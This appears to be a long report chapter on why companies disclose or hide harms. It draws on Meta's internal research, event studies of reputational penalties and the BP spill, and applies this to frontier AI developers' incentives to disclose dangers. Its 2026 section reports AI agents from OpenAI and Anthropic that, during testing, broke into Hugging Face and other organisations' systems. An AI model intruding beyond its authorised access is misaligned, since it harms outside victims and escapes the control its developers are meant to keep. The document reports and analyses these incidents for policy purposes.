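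The October ruling on Cambridge Analytica came eight and a half years after the story broke. The judge found that Facebook had intentionally deceived users, although the jury rejected the claim that it had lied about removing harmful content, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Ordered To Pay New Mexico $25 Billion For Deceiving Users* (2026). Meta says it will appeal. Its shares rose 2% after the announcement, perhaps because the state had asked for as much as $40 billion.

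For a firm that discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $25 billion penalty in late 2026 was equivalent to about $11 billion in March 2018. Few people at Facebook could have foreseen a penalty that large in 2015, when the company decided not to tell its users.

### The incentive not to look

The day after the Instagram article appeared, Zuckerberg emailed senior executives to ask whether Facebook should change how it researched social issues. The email became public in the New Mexico case. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, which reproduces a report from The Verge, quotes his complaint that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had worked "surprisingly well" for the company. He thought Facebook deserved credit for studying these issues.

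He had a point about incentives. A hypothetical company can study whether its product does serious harm. If it does, finding out early would save the company £6 million. But if the company keeps the finding secret, there is a 40% chance that it will leak, which would cost an extra £20 million because people would learn that the company knew. The expected loss from a leak is £8 million, which exceeds the £6 million saved, so a company that would keep the finding secret does better not to look.

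Now suppose that, if the harm is real, there is a 30% chance a court will fine the company £10 million for failing to check. Not checking then has an expected cost of £3 million, so the study is worth doing. Publishing the finding would also remove the risk of a leak, though the company would bear the cost of announcing it.

Internal research seems to have made Meta's legal position worse. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, notes that the states relied heavily on the research. Fortune (2019) cited an unnamed source who said Facebook wanted a quick privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission partly because it feared damaging internal emails.

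But Meta would have ended up in court even if it had done less research. Zuckerberg's email accused YouTube of refusing to look at its problems, and the Los Angeles jury still held YouTube 30% responsible. TikTok and Snap settled the same case before trial.

Facebook's executives did not stop the research in 2021. One product executive set out options ranging from putting sensitive research under central control to disbanding the teams that did it, and recommended central control. Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, thought continuing was "the responsible thing to do" but suggested limiting research to subjects where the data already linked a problem to Facebook's products. That rule would miss any harm that nobody had yet measured. Mosseri, who was about to testify to Congress, objected to announcing the change after his testimony: "It will leak, and it will make it look like I was hiding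 something." The company announced it before he testified.

In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta said the examples were selective and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since 2022. No court has ruled on the claims, and the number of approved studies doesn't show what the lawyers rejected or removed. Project Mercury ended before the leak, so Meta can't have ended it in response.

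The evidence that platforms restricted outside researchers is firmer. CJR, a journalism magazine, reports that a 2018 data-sharing project yielded very little usable data, some of it flawed, and that Meta disabled the accounts of some researchers who collected their own data. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to track popular posts. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, although its new owner also needed the money.

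Meta has also paid for research that it could not veto. For a study of the 2020 US election, two outside academics chose 15 others to work with company researchers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the company could not restrict their findings. Meta could still decide whether such a project happened. Michael Wagner, who observed the election study, judged the work trustworthy but called it "independence by permission" in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

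European law now limits that choice by requiring very large platforms to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this access too difficult. In the United States, the August settlement gives an independent auditor broad access to information at Meta. The auditor can take concerns directly to the states, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), so a worrying result could reach them without a leak.

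## How large and how lasting corporate penalties are on average

Meta, Volkswagen and Boeing are household names, and journalists followed their scandals for years. An ordinary company may lose much more or much less when the news comes out that it hid something. To find an average, financial researchers apply the same calculation to many cases.

### Computing the penalty

Suppose a firm loses $5 billion in market value when its misconduct becomes public, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. If investors expect it to pay $3 billion in fines and damages, the other $2 billion is the reputational penalty. It represents the profits investors expect the firm to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will avoid it or demand better terms.

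Researchers can't observe what fines and damages investors expected, so they usually subtract what the firm eventually paid from its loss in market value. This makes the estimate of the reputational penalty unreliable for any single firm. If a firm lost $5 billion in market value and investors had expected fines and damages of $4 billion, the true reputational penalty was $1 billion, even if the firm eventually paid less. Researchers rely on such errors cancelling out over many firms.

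When a firm has falsified its accounts, researchers must also subtract the amount by which the false figures inflated its share price. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, give the example of a firm with $100 of assets whose shares are worth 1.5 times as much, or $150. If its managers invent another $10 of assets, the shares rise to $165. When the truth comes out, the shares should fall by $15 even if everyone trusts the firm as much as before.

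The reputational penalty is what remains after these subtractions, so it includes some costs that have little to do with trust. For example, managers may spend months dealing with investigators instead of running the business, and the firm may have to pay for new financial controls.

### False accounts

Karpoff and colleagues studied all 585 cases in which US federal authorities took action over false financial records between 1978 and 2002. The 384 firms with enough data to break down their losses lost an average of 38% of their market value, counting only the days when news of their case came out.

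The firms lost about $153 billion in total. Fines and legal settlements account for 8.8% of the loss, and the correction of inflated share prices accounts for 24.5%. The remaining two-thirds is the reputational penalty. For each dollar of inflated value, a firm lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was reputational.

About half of these firms failed or left the stock market before their cases ended. Some may have falsified their accounts because they were already in trouble, in which case their shares might have collapsed anyway. But among the 194 firms that survived, reputational damage made up an even larger part of the loss, at 73%.

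The same data offer little evidence that firms lose less when they disclose a problem themselves. Firms that disclosed an accounting irregularity lost 25.5% on the day, compared with 25.2% for all the events that first drew attention to a case. However, many of the other events, such as corrected accounts, also came from the firm, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate self-disclosure from exposure by others. Some firms may also have disclosed the irregularity because they had no choice, for example after an auditor found it.

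### Customers, investors and everyone else

Polluters seem to suffer much smaller reputational losses. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties. A summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager, reports that the paper covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation.

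Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. They then applied the method to more recent violations and found that share prices fell by less, and that there was still no significant reputational penalty on average.

One possible explanation is that pollution mostly harms people who do no business with the polluter. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) tested this idea with companies, some of them foreign, that British regulators had punished between 2001 and 2011. Regulators then normally announced a case only when it was over, and gave the fine and any compensation in the same statement. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and its cost on the same day, whereas an American case could produce years of separate announcements.

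The researchers started with 341 cases and removed those that involved individuals or unlisted companies, and those in which the news had leaked or other events could have moved the share price. Of the 40 remaining cases, 26 involved harm to a firm's own customers or investors, for example through the sale of unsuitable mortgage products. The other 14 involved third parties, who were harmed by failings such as weak checks on money laundering.

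| Average, as a share of the firm's value | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Change after subtracting these payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The gains in the last column could easily be due to chance. Firms that had harmed customers or investors did not recover their losses over the following ten days.

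Fourteen third-party cases are too few to rule out a modest penalty. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% range from a loss of about 1.8% to a gain of about 2.7%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points when Armour and colleagues allowed for differences such as firm size and whether the case came after the 2007 financial crisis, but it remained statistically significant.

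The pattern makes sense if a reputational penalty is the value of lost future business. A bank that has sold unsuitable mortgages may have to offer better terms to new customers who have read about it. The neighbours of a polluting factory may be furious, but they can't withdraw their business if they never bought anything from it.

Victims also need an alternative to switch to. Teenagers who distrust Instagram can't take their friends with them if they leave, and airlines that distrust Boeing may wait years for an Airbus. Karpoff and colleagues, in their study of false financial accounts, found larger reputational losses at firms that relied more on implicit contracts (promises that no written agreement enforces). For example, a customer who buys software because she expects ten years of good support has good reason to leave when she learns that the company lies.

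Another explanation is that the share price falls because the firm must give up profitable misconduct. Armour and colleagues checked this by comparing wrongs that clearly raised profits, such as misleading advertisements, with wrongs that did not, such as failing to protect customers' data. The share price losses did not differ significantly, but a comparison of only 26 cases could easily miss a real difference.

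Investors also seem to care whether the firm was to blame. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines' shares fell significantly after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes.

Philipp Krüger's study of 2,116 events involving companies' social and environmental conduct appears to contradict the distinction between customers and third parties. According to Mirova's *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, share prices fell especially sharply when companies harmed communities or the environment. But a fall in the share price can reflect expected fines and clean-up costs, as it did for the polluters in the 2005 study. Krüger's result would contradict the distinction only if a large loss remained after subtracting those costs.

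Engelen (2025) found in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations* that accusations of human rights violations had no effect on companies' share prices. The victims are often workers or villagers far from the company's customers.

If markets don't punish harm to outsiders, more of the punishment has to come from the law. Armour, Mayer and Polo argued in a VoxEU column that fines should be much larger when the victims are third parties. In their sample, firms that harmed third parties had paid less in total than firms that harmed customers or investors, because they paid no compensation.

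### Dangerous products

Recalls are a closer comparison than false financial accounts for a company hiding a dangerous product, but the evidence on recalls is older and disputed. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported in 1985 that makers of recalled drugs and cars lost far more market value than the recalls cost them. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of significant losses.

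Recalls also involve different kinds of conduct. Some manufacturers announce a fault as soon as they find it, while others wait until regulators force them to act. An average over all recalls doesn't show how much the second group loses by waiting.

### Why the published averages are too high

As with the experiments on confession, journals' preference for significant results probably inflates the published losses. De Batz and Kočenda (2023), in *Financial Crime and Punishment*, tried to correct for this bias by pooling 480 estimates from 111 studies of financial crimes, such as insider trading and false accounts.

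The correction for publication bias compares precise estimates with imprecise ones. Without that bias, small studies should report losses both above and below those in large studies. If the small studies mostly report bigger losses, researchers have probably left some smaller estimates unpublished.

Across the published estimates, share prices fell by an average of 4.8% over the few days around the news, or 2.1% after the correction. The reputational penalty shrinks by a larger proportion, because fines and damages stay the same. If they cost a firm 1% of its value, its reputational penalty falls from 3.8% to 1.1%.

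Even the uncorrected average is far below the 38% that firms with false accounts lost in the 2008 study. That study added up losses from several announcements in each case, often over years, and included only cases that led to official action. De Batz and Kočenda also found that markets react more strongly to accounting fraud than to other financial crimes, and more strongly in the United States and other common-law countries than elsewhere. The channel the news came through made no detectable difference.

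Companies probably lose less when the accusations against them are less serious. Armour and colleagues note that a 2017 study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith found smaller reputational losses than earlier research had. They suggest the losses were smaller because the study included milder cases.

### Data breaches

Companies' share prices usually fall only slightly after a customer data breach. In one of the first event studies of such breaches, published in 2006, Alessandro Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Rahul Telang found that share prices fell by about 0.6% around the announcement, but that the loss soon shrank and stopped being statistically significant.

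This does not prove that the companies recovered, because event studies are poor at distinguishing brief losses from lasting ones. Suppose 80 companies each permanently lose 0.6% of their value, while their shares also move by about 2% a day for unrelated reasons. After one day, the average loss is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is clearly significant. After ten days, the unrelated movements have built up and the same loss is only about 0.8 times its standard error, so a permanent loss would look as though it had disappeared.

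Later research found that most breaches cost shareholders little. *Much Ado about Nothing*, a 2019 paper by Vernon Richardson, Rodney Smith and Marcia Watson, reported an average fall of less than 0.3%, with a few catastrophic exceptions.

In 2021 Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 1% when hackers took customers' financial information, but that other attacks had little effect. After thefts of financial information, sales also grew more slowly at large firms and retailers, which suggests that some customers went elsewhere.

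A breach also differs from a cover-up because the company is a victim of the hackers and, in many cases, announces the breach itself. Companies that withheld news of cyber-attacks had larger losses, which suggests that investors punish secrecy as well as weak security, although those attacks were also more severe.

### Petrol sales after the BP oil spill

Drivers can easily punish an oil company, because another petrol station is often nearby. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, at a well run by BP, killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, measured what happened at BP-branded petrol stations.

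In the month after the spill, sales volumes at BP stations fell by 4.2%, and their margins fell by 2.9 cents a gallon. The fall in volume understates the reaction, because stations that cut their margins probably kept some customers who would otherwise have left. For example, a station that sold 100,000 gallons a month at a margin of 15 cents would have earned $15,000 before the spill and about $11,600 after it, or 23% less.

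So customers did react to harm that fell mainly on other people, contrary to the simplest distinction between customers and third parties. But independent owners ran most BP stations in the United States, so local businesses bore much of the punishment. The lost sales were also tiny compared with BP's other costs. By 2018 the company estimated that the spill had cost it about $65 billion in total, mostly for clean-up, compensation and penalties.

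The reaction was weaker where BP had advertised more. Its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign had presented the company as environmentally responsible from 2000 to 2008. Such advertising might therefore reduce the penalty for misconduct, and Barrage and colleagues conclude that this may give firms a reason to buy green advertising without doing anything for the environment. However, BP did not choose at random where to advertise, and drivers in those places may have differed in other ways.

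BP also misinformed Congress about how fast the oil was escaping, and in 2012 it pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress. Drivers in the first month didn't know this, so their reaction is evidence of how customers respond when a company causes harm, but little evidence of how they respond when it plays the harm down.

### Undetected cases and early suspicion

All these averages come from detected misconduct. US authorities eventually catch and punish only 3.5% of financial misrepresentations, according to an estimate by Alawadhi and colleagues that de Batz and Kočenda cite. If so, a firm that inflates its value by a dollar can expect an extra loss of only about 11 cents, or 3.5% of the $3.08 from the study of false accounts.

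The chance of detection may be much higher. Karpoff and colleagues note that there were about 40% as many enforcement actions as firms that restated their accounts. If the chance of detection were 40%, the expected extra loss would be $1.23. They call this a very rough guide, since firms can restate their accounts for innocent reasons and many firms that cheat never restate them. Regulators may also tend to catch the worst offenders, in which case exposure would cost the typical hidden offender less than the average suggests.

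Investors may also suspect a problem before anyone confirms it. In the opening example, exposure costs a firm $5 billion, of which $3 billion is fines and damages. If investors think beforehand that there is a 40% chance of this, they will already have lowered the firm's value by $2 billion, so exposure lowers it by only another $3 billion. A researcher who subtracts the fines and damages from that second drop will find no reputational penalty, although the true penalty is $2 billion.

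Armour and colleagues tried to limit this problem by removing 28 cases where information had come out early, and they found no unusual share price movement earlier than the day before the announcement. This check can detect a recent leak, but not a suspicion that investors have held for years.

### Share prices and public trust

A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so distrust affects it only if they expect the distrust to cost the company money. Facebook's users, for example, could trust the company less but keep using it. Shares may also fall because investors expect stricter regulation, even if customers trust the company as much as before.

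This is a particular problem with false accounts, which produced the largest penalties. Firms that published false accounts deceived investors, who set share prices, so investors' distrust lowered those prices directly. If a drug company hides a side effect, by contrast, investors will lower its share price only as far as they expect patients, doctors, regulators and courts to cost it money.

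## What the evidence implies for frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer that finds a danger in its own system faces much the same choice as a drug company that finds a side effect. Under the threshold rule, disclosing is in the developer's interest when the chance of exposure (*p*) is greater than *S*/(*dC*), where *S* is its loss from disclosing, *C* is its loss if someone else exposes the danger, and *d* is the discount factor for delay. For AI, the result depends heavily on whether outsiders could ever confirm the danger.

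### Checkable facts and private judgements

Outsiders can in principle check whether a model broke into another company's systems, how it scored on a test of dangerous abilities, or whether the developer ran the tests it promised. There are records of such facts, and several employees usually know about them. If an incident has a victim, the victim may also notice it.

A developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is much harder to check. Suppose executives privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 10% but publicly say 1%. Only a catastrophe would count strongly against the public figure. If the decade passes safely, an observer who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right should still give the 10% figure a 48% chance of being right.

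The private belief can still leak. If the chief executive had written "10%" in an email, it would contradict the public statement whatever the true risk was, and people would probably treat the statement as a lie. Executives can avoid this by never asking for an estimate, just as a company can avoid a damaging leak by not doing the research.

### Reporting laws, whistleblowers and outside evaluators

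Two major laws already require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents, and a third is about to.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must hear about a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A state emergency office, normally within 15 days |
| EU AI Act | Reporting duty since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office, without undue delay |
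| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A state office, within 72 hours |

These reports go to governments, not to the public. California exempts them from its public-records law and provides only for anonymised summaries. The laws therefore raise the chance that a regulator learns of an incident much more than the chance that customers do.

The definitions also leave gaps. Under SB 53, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. If a model breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the incident might be reportable only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

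SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This is one of the few rules under which a developer's private judgements matter, because an internal estimate could prove bad faith. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI and Anthropic. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* puts their valuations at close to $1 trillion. The law is more likely to change a developer's behaviour by raising the risk of exposure than by threatening a fine.

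Whistleblower protection could matter more. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities. In the earlier example, twenty people who each had a 2% chance of revealing a secret produced a 33% chance of a leak. If legal protection doubled each person's chance to 4%, the chance of a leak would rise to about 56%. If delay did not matter, a firm that would lose twice as much from exposure as from confession would then do better to disclose.

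Outside evaluators and auditors can find problems that the developer missed or kept quiet about. They also let the public know that the developer has test results, which makes silence more suspicious. Both effects are weaker if the evaluator needs the developer's permission to publish. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, would publish their findings along with the terms of their engagement, which would let readers judge how independent the evaluators were.

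None of this lets anyone verify the chance of catastrophe itself. An auditor can confirm that a model failed a test, but experts who accept the result may still disagree about what it means for the risk over the next ten years.

### When the company cannot pay for the harm

A catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer. Companies that harm third parties seem to lose little market value beyond the cost of fines and damages, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the developer's own loss, *C*, may be tiny compared with the harm.

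A hypothetical flaw has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. Disclosing it would lead regulators to block the product, which would prevent the disaster. If nothing else could reveal the flaw and *d* is 0.9, disclosure is in the company's financial interest only if it costs less than 4.5% of the company's value. That limit doesn't depend on how many people the disaster would kill.

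The incentive to disclose a flaw is even weaker if disclosure wouldn't prevent the disaster. The harm alone would bankrupt the company, so having hidden the flaw would cost it nothing extra. Executives may fear prison or their own deaths, but those aren't financial losses to the company.

In this example, the public learns of the danger only when the disaster happens, which is too late for a warning to help. Smaller incidents can reveal part of a danger earlier, and several came to light in 2026.

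### Who spoke first in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing.

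| Incident | Who spoke first | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Announced on 16 July; OpenAI identified its models on 21 July |
| Three intrusions by Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Found on 24 July; announced on 30 July |
| An incident at Google | The press | Google confirmed it after a report appeared |
| Access that OpenAI reported to Australia | OpenAI | Learned of it in August; told Australia in September |

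The first case is partly exposure and partly confession, since Hugging Face revealed the attack but OpenAI disclosed who was responsible. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said in its first statement that its own security team had discovered the models' unusual activity. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face announced it. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had noticed only the part of the problem inside its own systems.

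Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI spoke, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement may have helped OpenAI, because people find it harder to forgive bad intentions than mistakes.

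The Record noted that OpenAI's first account did not say what data the agents had accessed or how long they had had access. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding more details by 24 July. OpenAI then disclosed that the agents had also accessed accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). On 26 August OpenAI and two independent research groups published technical reports, but the headline of Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still referred to what the company had not disclosed.

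In the mock-trial research, detailed confessions worked better than vague ones. But a developer that waits for all the details may lose the chance to speak first, and one that speaks early may have to correct itself publicly several times.

Anthropic's case is the clearest self-disclosure, although a rival prompted it. By its own account, Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day, and told the affected organisations on 27 July. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. The company acted quickly once it began the review, but the earliest incident had happened in April.

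The State of AI reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Without the review, the chance of exposure, *p*, might have been quite low for those two incidents, even though the evidence was in Anthropic's files. OpenAI's announcement raised that chance by showing everyone what to look for. One developer's candour can therefore raise *p* for its rivals.

Anthropic drew criticism even though it disclosed the incidents itself. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress called for hearings and a full investigation into the company's culpability. This is part of *S*, though Congress might have reacted more harshly if a journalist had uncovered the incidents. Anthropic may also have suffered less damage because it went second. In the experiment on online retailers, a crisis did less damage when similar crises were common across the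 industry.

These cases can't show whether speaking first protected trust, because they differ in seriousness and in who was affected, and the two best-documented announcements came only nine days apart.

### What the 2026 surveys measured

The survey question that comes closest to asking about candour is in *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, which surveyed 1,048 American adults on 6 May. Only 13% agreed that AI companies are "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products", while 33% agreed that they "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks". At least 54% therefore agreed with neither, which may mean that many people had no firm view.

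Other organisations asked different questions. YouGov (2026) asked about AI itself, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about businesses that use it. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), which came from a consultancy, compared companies. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* asked about slowing AI development.

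| Survey of Americans | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February | How much they trust AI | 58% not much or not at all |
| Veleonis, May | Which of eight companies they trust most to develop AI responsibly | 59% none or unsure; Google came first with 10% |
| Gallup, 2026 | How much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 |
| Just Capital, August | Whether a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models | 55% said it would |

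About three in five people in Britain had an unfavourable view of AI companies, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular.

Survey results on trust in AI developers depend a good deal on the question and on who answers it. In Laughlin's figures for March and April, slightly more Americans trusted OpenAI and Anthropic than distrusted them. In the Veleonis survey of registered voters, however, negative views of both companies exceeded positive ones by at least 20 points. Those voters also thought worse of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, than of Anthropic's, Dario Amodei. TechSpot reports that Altman came second among nine technology leaders when CNBC asked people aged 18 to 34 whether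 they trusted each to act responsibly on AI, though at least 65% distrusted each leader.

Trust was already falling before July. Laughlin's average for ten AI brands peaked in October 2025 and had fallen about a third by April 2026. Politics explains some of the recent change. Axios (2026) reports that the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of OpenAI's reputation grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points in 2026.

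General concern about AI has changed less than many headlines suggest. In a Pew survey reported by Euronews (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, but the figure had already reached 52% in 2023 (IPS Journal).

As with Facebook, people keep using products from companies they distrust. The share of Americans who said they used AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, according to Laughlin. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half the British public used AI every week in late 2026.

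No poll, usage figure or experiment published by December 2026 seems to isolate how an AI developer's candour affects trust in it. The May surveys were conducted before any of the incidents became public. In the August survey, people predicted how they would react to a slowdown, and such predictions are a weak guide to real reactions.

A pollster could compare the change in trust in OpenAI after July with the change for Anthropic. If 2,000 people rated each company every month, the difference between the two changes would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, based on the spread of answers in Laughlin's figures. Trust in the leading AI brands moved by 6 points at most over the previous year, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect. In addition, 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic.

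### Warnings that sound like advertising

A developer that warns its technology could be catastrophically powerful is also telling investors and customers that the technology is powerful, so some people suspect that such warnings are marketing. This suspicion could remove much of the benefit of candour. In one experiment, confession stopped helping companies once participants noticed that the message was meant to persuade them.

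A warning is better evidence of what a developer believes when fewer developers would give it insincerely. Suppose 80% of developers who believe their model is dangerous say so, and 40% of those who don't believe it say so anyway for publicity. Hearing a warning then doubles the odds that the developer believes it. If 80% of those who don't believe it also warn, a warning is no evidence of what the developer believes.

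Other critics complain that the warnings have made the public uneasy. Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet* makes this argument and cites Amodei's remark that there is a 25% chance of AI development going "really, really badly". If warnings put customers off, they are more believable, because a developer loses business by giving them. But the same warnings may also impress investors, and a developer that gains more from investors than it loses from customers has an incentive to exaggerate.

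A warning can be true and sincere even if the developer profits from it. A developer that wants to be believed can take steps that an insincere one would have reason to avoid, such as delaying a release or letting outsiders publish test results it can't control. Admitting a specific failure is also more convincing than giving a general warning about AI, because the admission gives people a reason to doubt the company's competence. However, an account of a model escaping its developer's control may also serve as advertising for the model's capabilities.

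Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He doubted that any public relations campaign could change it but thought that curing cancer might. Curing cancer would demonstrate a developer's competence without showing that it is honest about danger.

### Less candid rivals

A developer that discloses a flaw may lose customers to a rival that has the same flaw and says nothing. Those customers would be no safer, and the rival would learn that staying silent wins customers. This risk raises *S*, especially for business customers who can switch models fairly easily.

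Spillover has the opposite effect on the rival, because people who think less of AI in general may leave both companies. Trent (2026) argues in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* that people treat AI as a single category, so a failure at one company counts against all of them. This is plausible for companies most people have never heard of, and other German carmakers seem to have suffered after Volkswagen's fraud. But Trent gives no measurement of spillover, and people do distinguish between better-known brands. According to Laughlin, trust in Google's Gemini rose by 6 points in the year to April 2026, while trust in Elon Musk's xAI fell by 5.5.

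Spillover may not discourage candour. If a developer bears 30% of the industry's loss whether it confesses or someone exposes it, *S* and *C* both shrink to 30% of the total, so the threshold stays the same. Switching matters more because it adds a loss that falls only on the company that discloses the risk.

Laws that make every developer disclose the same facts publicly would reduce the competitive disadvantage of disclosing risks, since customers could no longer mistake a rival's silence for safety. Confidential reports to a government office don't solve this problem.

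### Regulators, staff and business customers

Candour is more likely to benefit a developer when its audience can check what it says and will deal with it for years. A regulator can demand documents, and it can keep restricting a company long after the public has lost interest. The Federal Aviation Administration took nearly six years to let Boeing resume some of its own safety approvals. A developer that expects to seek approval for many future models therefore has a lot to lose from one discovered lie. According to IPS Journal, widespread distrust also tends to produce demands for stricter regulation, which then affects the whole industry.

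A regulator's approval may do little to reassure the public, however. Only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Employees often know about a danger before anyone else and can compare what they know with what their employer tells the public. If they conclude that the company is lying, they may leave or talk to a journalist. Being open about mistakes can also encourage employees to report problems. Staff at the University of Michigan's hospitals reported far more incidents internally after the hospitals began admitting errors to patients, although the hospitals made other changes at the same time. If a developer punishes employees who report problems, it may never hear about a flaw that later ruins the company.

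Business customers depend on promises about a model's future behaviour that they can't fully write into a contract. Companies that relied heavily on such promises suffered larger reputational losses when investigators found that their accounts were false. A bank that builds its customer service around one developer's model has good reason to ask about past incidents, and it can make access to test results a condition of buying, which ordinary users can't do.

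The heaviest individual users may also value caution. In the Just Capital survey, 72% of daily AI users said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models, compared with 55% of all adults. But 46% of daily users thought more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem if development paused, so some of them might not wait for a slower developer.

These audiences can often discover incidents, failed tests and broken commitments and act on what they find, which gives developers a reason to be candid about them. They have much less power to make a developer disclose its private estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A company that considers only its reputation could keep that estimate to itself, even when the people at risk would most want to know it.
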